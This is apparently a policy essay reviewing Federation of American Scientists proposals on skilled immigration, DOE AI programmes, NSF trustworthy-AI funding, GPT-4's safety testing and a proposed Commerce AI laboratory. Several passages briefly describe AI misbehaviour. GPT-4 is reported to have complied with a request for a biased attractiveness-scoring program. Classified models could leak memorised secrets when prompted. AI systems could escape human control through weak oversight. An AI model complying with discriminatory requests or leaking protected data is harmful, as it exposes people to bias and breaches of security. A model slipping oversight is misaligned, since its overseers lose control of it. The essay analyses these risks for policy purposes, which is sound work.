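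Kaushik and O'Brien concede much of this in American Affairs. They write that claims of labour shortages "are often overblown", because a tight market draws in new workers. They accept that outsourcing and staffing firms exploit the H-1B lottery, get nearly half of the new visas and "really do depress wages", and that tying workers to one employer creates unfair competition. But they argue that advanced research is different. Unemployment among American-trained science and engineering PhDs was 1.6% in early 2021, while the rest of the economy was still recovering from the pandemic, and training more people takes too long to meet the needs of industrial policy.

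They also point out that the median foreign-born worker in science and technology earns $17,000 more than the median American-born one, and that some of the gap remains after adjusting for age and education. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the comparison includes naturalised citizens and green card holders, who can change jobs freely, while Hira's complaint is about people on H-1Bs. An average can also hide the undercutting that they admit is happening at outsourcing firms.

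The remedies are more convincing than the statistic. Kaushik and O'Brien would give H-1Bs to the applicants with the highest salary offers and let holders change jobs easily. Outsourcers offering modest pay would no longer get the visas, and good engineers who were underpaid would soon leave for other employers. Both changes answer Hira's objection. Kaushik and O'Brien warn, though, that a badly designed ranking could shut out recent graduates, who earn less at first but may contribute more over a career.

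The Trump administration adopted a rule that sounds similar. Since the 2026 lottery, applicants in higher wage tiers have had better odds, with four entries for the top tier and one for the bottom. But each occupation has its own tiers, so in Neufeld's example, a mid-career acupuncturist earning $68,000 gets better odds than a children's surgeon starting out on $260,000. A new AI PhD can face the same disadvantage as the surgeon. Outsourcers may even gain, because they tend to sponsor experienced workers.

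Kraus cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the proposed version of the rule would raise the median H-1B salary by only 3%. Neufeld's simulations suggest that a straight ranking by pay would raise the programme's economic value by 88% over ten years. The institute campaigns for that ranking, so its figure deserves some caution, but the contrast between the two designs follows from how they work. The administration adopted the idea of favouring higher pay without the straight ranking that made it useful. The selection rule also does nothing to help visa holders change jobs.

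The administration's other major change was a $100,000 fee on new H-1Bs, which Trump imposed by proclamation in September 2025. It applies to people hired from abroad but, Neufeld told Congress, not to students already in the country who switch to an H-1B, which is the main route for AI researchers. Between 2017 and 2022, universities, research hospitals and other employers exempt from the cap used H-1Bs to hire 14,000 PhDs and 5,000 physicians from abroad, and he thinks the fee would have blocked most of those hires.

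Judge Leo Sorokin struck the fee down in June 2026 in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). An appeals court refused to suspend the ruling on 24 July (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security then proposed a $103,265 fee through the ordinary rule-making process, with comments due by 24 September (Bureaucracy Times, *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee*, 2026). Trump also extended the original order while the appeals continued (Pavithran, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*, 2026). The renewal came with further limits on hiring skilled foreigners (Anderson, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, 2026). In late September, the fee was therefore still official policy, but the government couldn't collect it.

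Kaushik and O'Brien support auctioning a special visa for chip engineers and spending the proceeds on training Americans, so they aren't opposed to charging for visas. An auction would give places to the employers who value them most. A flat $100,000 fee also discourages low-paying employers, but it makes no exception for a university that wants a particular physicist.

### Green cards and Congress

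Agencies can speed up the green card process but can't raise the number of cards, which limits several of the proposals in Kaushik's analysis. Employers normally have to show that no suitable American is available, which takes about 300 days, but they can skip this test for occupations on the Schedule A list. The list has not changed since 1991, and Kaushik and O'Brien were still asking for an update in late 2024, a year after Biden's order. Adding AI jobs to it would save a researcher most of a year, but that is little help to an Indian researcher facing a wait of decades.

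The O-1 visa has no cap, so its criteria for "extraordinary ability" matter more. In an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, Kaushik objected that these criteria favour people with major awards, which researchers rarely have early in their careers. He also wanted the stricter test for the EB-1, a green card category for similar people, to match the test for the O-1A, the version of the O-1 for scientists. According to the American Affairs article, the Biden administration used the O-1 more, especially for scientists and engineers. The article called for the next administration to simplify applications further.

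Kaushik's two boldest ideas relied on a general instruction to use "discretionary authorities" to attract AI experts. One was to grant parole, which is permission to enter and stay without a visa, to elite researchers whose presence would bring a significant public benefit. The other was to recapture green cards that had gone unused because of administrative failure. As a precedent, he cited the more than 140,000 visas that the government reissued after officials wrongly counted Cuban refugees against a quota for the Western Hemisphere.

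The Cuban case isn't a close precedent, because officials had counted those visas against the wrong quota, whereas the recent ones went unused. A court might well see the two differently. Kaushik's figure of 300,000 cards was explicitly hypothetical, and if families took their usual share, fewer than 150,000 workers in all fields would benefit. Neither idea seems to have been adopted. In March 2026 the backlog was over a million approved petitions and still growing, and Neufeld was asking Congress for just 80 green cards a year to recruit the world's top scientists.

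In 2022, the House passed a bill that would have made a much larger change by exempting foreigners with doctorates in science and engineering, and some with master's degrees, from the green card caps. Negotiators left the exemption out of the CHIPS and Science Act, which became law that August.

In May 2023, 70 former officials and other experts tried again with a letter to the House committee on competition with China, Axios reported in *Experts push Congress for more high skilled immigrants to compete with China*. They included former energy secretary Steven Chu and Jack Shanahan, the general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre. Many had signed a letter supporting the 2022 exemption, but this time they asked only for a hearing and a report with recommendations. Kaushik, speaking for FAS, told Axios that Congress would show it was taking competition with China seriously "the day they address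 STEM immigration". The office of the committee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, replied that America should improve science education and attract "properly vetted" foreign talent.

The committee later recommended a narrow programme that would give conditional green cards to vetted technologists from close allies and partners so that they could work on defence-funded research. India would qualify because it belongs to the Quad, its security partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia. The programme would exclude China, the largest foreign source of top AI researchers in America.

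Kaushik and O'Brien want Congress to go much further and abolish the country limits, and to create a green card for people who consistently earn in roughly the top 5%. Ending the limits would be fairer to Indians, but without more green cards it would lengthen the wait for everyone else. The article cites a poll in which 78% of voters, and 71% of Trump voters, favoured more skilled immigration. O'Brien's employer ran the poll, though Kraus cites similar results from Pew. Support has been broad since at least 2018, but Congress has barely changed the caps since 1990.

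## What did they want the government to build, fund and test in AI?

As well as bringing researchers into the country, Kaushik wanted the government to do more AI work itself. The statement for the Senate energy committee's September 2023 hearing endorsed two proposals. One was an Office of Critical and Emerging Technology at the Department of Energy, which would measure American technology against that of rivals, watch for threatening surprises and coordinate with defence and intelligence agencies. The other was Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), a programme costing billions of dollars a year to build AI at the department's 17 national laboratories.

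Neither idea was Kaushik's own. The department had published a blueprint for AI at its laboratories that May, and its deputy secretary made much the same case to senators. In *Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk*, Turk (2023) said that the department ran four of the world's ten fastest openly benchmarked supercomputers and produced more scientific data than anyone else in the country.

Kaushik wanted the laboratories to use those machines to train two kinds of model. Scientific models would learn from physical measurements, such as seismic and electromagnetic signals, and help with tasks like keeping the power grid stable. Classified models would learn from secret data and help the government track objects in space, defend against biological attack and stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

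The laboratories would also test other developers' models, including foreign ones outside American regulators' authority. The statement is vague about how they would do this. It gives examples of systems that need testing, from large language models to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. To pass, a model should be safe, ethical and in line with "our societal values".

Kaushik made a narrower and better case in his 2024 testimony, which he gave after leaving FAS. He called the laboratories "ideally suited" to building tools that test other models for proliferation risks. He also praised their work on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats with the AI Safety Institute, a new testing body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A tester needs secret information to judge whether a chatbot's advice on bomb design would work. Turk had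 similarly argued in 2023 that companies can't know all the risks of their own products because the intelligence and security agencies hold much of the relevant information.

### A single point of attack

Kaushik supported classified models but warned that one could give adversaries "a single point of attack to extract classified data". Governments protect secrets partly by splitting them up, so that a spy who compromises one official gets only the files that official could see. Training one model on many of those files undoes that separation. Language models memorise some of their training text and can repeat it when prompted in the right way. An intruder who copied the model, or got permission to use it, might be able to extract material from offices that had never shared files with each other.

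Turk had presented classified models to the same committee as a way of protecting secrets, presumably because officials could then use AI without giving sensitive material to a commercial system. A government model does keep the data away from companies, but it also gives thieves a single, very valuable target. Turk mentioned that one nuclear weapons laboratory was building a system to manage all of its data, across classification levels, close to the computers that would use it. This makes training easier, but it also concentrates the data in the way Kaushik was worried about.

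He gave little detail about a remedy. In 2023 he asked only that the systems be "safe, secure, and reliable", and in 2024 he told a reporter that advanced cybersecurity and security by design would be critical. Separate models could be trained on separate sets of secrets, but they would miss the connections between those sets, which are a large part of the reason for building a classified model. *Accelerating Materials Science with AI and Robotics*, a later Federation of American Scientists memo in a collection of outside proposals, is more practical. It would limit models trained on sensitive data to selected users and monitor what they do. It also discusses federated learning, which trains a model on several datasets without moving them to one place. This would help protect the data, but the finished model could still leak what it had memorised.

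### What became of the office and FASST

The department set up the office, and Helena Fu was its director by May 2024. The department announced FASST that month, according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*. Fu said FASST would take on problems that private companies wouldn't or couldn't invest in, and that its models would be less like chatbots and more like systems that work in the language of biology, chemistry or physics. Kaushik, by then at Beacon, called FASST "arguably the most important AI initiative yet from the Biden administration".

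President Biden had asked Congress for $455 million. Kaushik called this a starting point and thought the programme would need tens of billions of dollars over five years. In July 2024 a Senate bill proposed $2.4 billion a year (Dabbs, 2024, *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research*). That is over five times Biden's request, but the five-year total of $12 billion is still less than Kaushik thought necessary. There is no sign that Congress passed the bill.

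The idea continued after the Biden administration under another name. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which, according to the Atlantic Council, is meant to build an AI platform that uses scientific data to speed up discovery through the Energy Department's laboratories. In February 2026 the department added a consortium of laboratories, companies and universities, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE launches Genesis consortium* (2026). Genesis has much the same purpose as FASST and uses the same laboratories, so it is in effect FASST's successor, whether or not officials worked from the old plans. That doesn't mean FAS had much influence on it. Kaushik had endorsed a programme that the laboratories already wanted, and two administrations of different parties then supported it for their own reasons.

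### How much money went to trustworthy AI?

Kaushik and Alexander also wanted the government to pay for research that makes AI systems trustworthy, meaning safe, reliable, interpretable, respectful of privacy and free of harmful bias. The National Science Foundation (NSF) spends nearly $800 million a year on AI research, of which around $20 million, or 2.5%, went to programmes devoted specifically to trustworthy AI. Ordinary grants can cover the same subjects, but NSF had never said how many did. They tried to find out in *Trust Issues*, which the Federation of American Scientists published in September 2023.

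They searched NSF's public database for grants from its computing directorate that mentioned terms such as "machine learning" or "computer vision", and found about 1,000 for each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022. They made the search deliberately too broad so that it would miss very few AI grants. They then drew 100 grants at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, and sorted them by hand. Each grant went into one of four trustworthy AI categories or was classed as work on AI capabilities, an application of AI to another field, or unrelated to AI.

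| Research area | Share of the directorate's AI money | Trend found, 2018–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | About 6% | None |
| Interpretability | About 2% | No substantial growth |
| Fairness | About 2% | None |
| Privacy | 0.1% rising to about 5% (summary); under 1% rising to over 6% (body) | Sharp rise |
| All four together | Usually 10–15% | None |

Counting grants with a partial focus on trustworthy AI raises the total to about 18%. The total depends heavily on judgment, because a project that makes a model both more accurate and easier to interpret could reasonably go in either group. Kaushik and Alexander told readers to treat the estimates cautiously and published a list showing how they had sorted each grant.

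The small sample is a bigger problem. Suppose that 50 of the 100 grants in a year's sample were really about AI, and that 12% of those were about trustworthiness. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of grants. The margin here is about 9 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 21%. Pooling all five years raises n to 250 and cuts the margin to about 4 points, or a range of 8% to 16%. The real margins are probably wider, since the study measures money and one large grant can change a year's figure substantially.

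The pooled estimate is good enough to show that trustworthy AI received a small minority of the money, but the yearly figures can reveal only large changes. The share would have had to change by about 13 percentage points between two years for the study to rule out chance, so it could have doubled without being detected.

Even the rise in privacy research, the most striking result, is shaky. If the grants were of equal size, 6% of 50 would be three grants. If three grants were divided at random between two samples of equal size, all three would fall in the later one about 12% of the time. The study dates the increase to around 2020, and a rise lasting several years would be harder to attribute to chance. But the study's summary and body give different end points, about 5% in one and over 6% in the other.

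The results aren't quite consistent either. If robustness, interpretability and fairness together stayed at about 10% while privacy rose from almost nothing to 5% or 6%, the total should have risen from about 10% to about 16%, but Kaushik and Alexander found no trend in it. Random variation could explain the difference, but the results would still give little support to their complaint that NSF's spending had not matched its statements. The study also couldn't test some of those statements, because they appeared in a 2023 strategy and a budget request for 2024, and the data end in 2022.

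The Federation of American Scientists recommended that NSF create larger programmes for specific problems in trustworthy AI, ask every applicant for an AI grant how the project would contribute, and concentrate on techniques for large models such as GPT-4. It argued that companies may have too little incentive to do this research themselves. That may well be true, but the study didn't measure what companies spend on it, and without that figure it's impossible to judge whether 12% is too little.

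### Rules without a pass mark

Four months earlier, the pair had examined how OpenAI decided that GPT-4 was ready for the public. Their paper, *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up*, compares the company's account of its safety work with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023. OpenAI had brought in more than 50 outside experts to find ways the model could fail or cause harm. It then used ratings from human reviewers to train the model to avoid many of the bad answers. The released model still failed in some cases, such as when it complied with a request for a program that scored people's attractiveness by gender and race.

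Under NIST's framework, developers should map, measure and manage risks, and govern the whole process. Kaushik and Alexander matched OpenAI's work to the first three functions but didn't assess how the company governed itself. More importantly, they found the framework vague. Developers should "regularly" weigh the costs of failure, for example, but the framework doesn't specify how often or how much failure is too much. They should also establish a system's intended purpose, which is hard when millions of people will use it in ways nobody has foreseen. A company could follow all of this advice and still release a dangerous model. In their post, Kaushik and Alexander therefore asked Congress to fund NIST to write concrete measures and build test facilities for the most advanced systems.

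In July 2023 they proposed making the same framework compulsory for any AI project with federal money. This is the second of the proposals in the Federation of American Scientists' *Six Policy Ideas for the National AI Strategy*, a summary of advice to the Biden White House. The others were:

- a risk assessment before the release of any frontier model, which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce
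- more NSF money for trustworthy AI
- security standards for AI services that the government buys, modelled on its existing rules for cloud computing
- a Department of Homeland Security database of AI failures and misuse
- a simpler way for AI researchers on J-1 exchange visas to avoid the two-year return rule.

The order of these reforms matters. Making the 2023 framework compulsory would mostly have produced paperwork, for the reasons Kaushik and Alexander had given in May. A requirement would have changed what developers did if NIST had first written measures that a model could pass or fail. The enforcement plan was also doubtful, because the commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and using that power to demand tests before a product had deceived or hurt anyone would probably have led to a court challenge.

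The failure database was the most practical of the six. It would have started with voluntary reports, and the department could have built on databases that outside groups already ran.

### Public trust

When FAS staff returned to AI in 2025, they gave China less prominence. Kaushik had opened the case for FASST with the Chinese Communist Party's plans for technology, while Stephenson more often started from Americans' distrust of AI. According to summaries on the FAS profile page, the March 2025 public comment offered ways to keep America's lead, speed up adoption and keep AI systems secure and trustworthy. In July, Stephenson assessed the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and argued that a lack of public trust could hold back innovation and adoption. He added that low standards would put the country at a strategic disadvantage to its competitors.

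Competition was still part of the argument, but now as a reason for higher standards. The argument is strongest for buyers such as hospitals and government agencies, which can refuse a system they can't check. It is weaker for ordinary consumers, who often use products they don't trust.

The change of president probably influenced how the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) worded its proposals. Early in 2025 FAS wrote to the White House budget office, asking it to keep the detailed public lists of how agencies use AI and quoting an order from Trump's first term about public trust in AI. The lists had grown to more than 1,700 uses by the end of 2024. The Department of Homeland Security had identified 29 of its own uses as high-risk and documented its precautions for 24 of them. In June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a cover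 for "censorship and regulations", and renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Dept to Reorganize AI Safety Institute to Advance AI Development* reported. This gave anyone who wanted the government to test AI a good reason to talk about exports and adoption.

Stephenson's last pieces for FAS were about fairness. A May 2026 report on face recognition counted at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States after a mistaken match, and attributed such errors as much to people as to machines. If so, testing the software alone won't prevent them, because a police officer may still trust a weak match. A policy agenda in June extended the subject to healthcare, government benefits, education and work.

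### A new laboratory at Commerce

The most detailed proposal of this period is *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, from February 2026. The Department of Commerce is involved in nearly two-fifths of the recommendations in Trump's plan, including those on testing models, setting international standards and controlling exports. The memo argues that the department can't hire enough experts to do this work. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much.

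Stephenson's solution was a federally funded research and development center, a laboratory that the government pays for and an outside organisation runs. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory is one, and so are Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley, two of the Energy Department laboratories that Kaushik wanted to use. Stephenson considered those two unsuitable because their AI work is mainly about scientific discovery. FAS staff had moved from wanting the Energy Department to test AI models to wanting a separate laboratory to test them for the Commerce Department.

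A small version of the new laboratory would employ a few dozen people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The memo compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million, or roughly $186,000 per employee, including overheads. The federal pay cap is a little under $200,000, so a laboratory with that budget couldn't come close to matching what companies pay new PhDs. The memo's partial answer is that some researchers would accept less money for the freedom to choose important problems and publish the results. This is plausible, since people do leave industry for universities.

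The plan is also somewhat circular. Federal rules require an agency to have enough expertise of its own to judge such a laboratory's work. The memo gives that job to CAISI, yet the case for the laboratory is that government bodies like CAISI struggle to hire experts. In June 2025 FAS had published a competing proposal from outside contributors to enlarge CAISI itself. According to IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, that would cost $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up. The yearly cost is similar to that of Stephenson's full laboratory. Enlarging CAISI would avoid the roughly 18 months needed to create a new centre, but it would leave the pay cap in place.

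There is no sign that Commerce has acted on the proposed laboratory. Three weeks after the memo came out, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a bill, *To establish artificial intelligence standards, metrics, and evaluation tools* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which went to the commerce committee. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the administration had made verifiable progress on most of the 103 recommendations in its wider plan by late August 2026, though progress can fall well short of completion.

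### Planning for several futures

*Converging Risks*, the May 2026 report by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the Future of Life Institute, is the broadest of these works. FAS sorted opinion about AI into three camps. The first thinks AI is overhyped, the second expects a powerful but manageable technology like electricity, and the third thinks AI systems could become so capable and independent that humans lose control of them. FAS mostly set aside the first view and looked for policies that would make sense under either of the other two.

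The report analyses danger with a formula from national security planning: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Because the terms multiply, if AI raised each by 20%, the total risk would rise by 73%. The formula works well for a terrorist who uses a chatbot to plan an attack on a poorly defended water system. It works less well for loss of control, as FAS partly acknowledged, because there a weakness in human oversight turns the AI system into a threat. Threat and vulnerability then describe the same thing, and it is unclear what multiplying them would mean.

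FAS staff wanted the government to build its own AI expertise, so that agencies can judge claims about AI without relying entirely on the companies that make it. They also wanted better testing, including monitoring after release and checks for signs that AI has started to automate AI research. For any proposal, they wanted officials to ask whether the evidence for or against it would arrive in time to change course. That question is the most useful part of the framework, because it separates risks that the government can study first from those it has to prepare for while still unsure. A new group of FAS fellows has taken on some of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) lists better evaluation of frontier models for government use among their projects.
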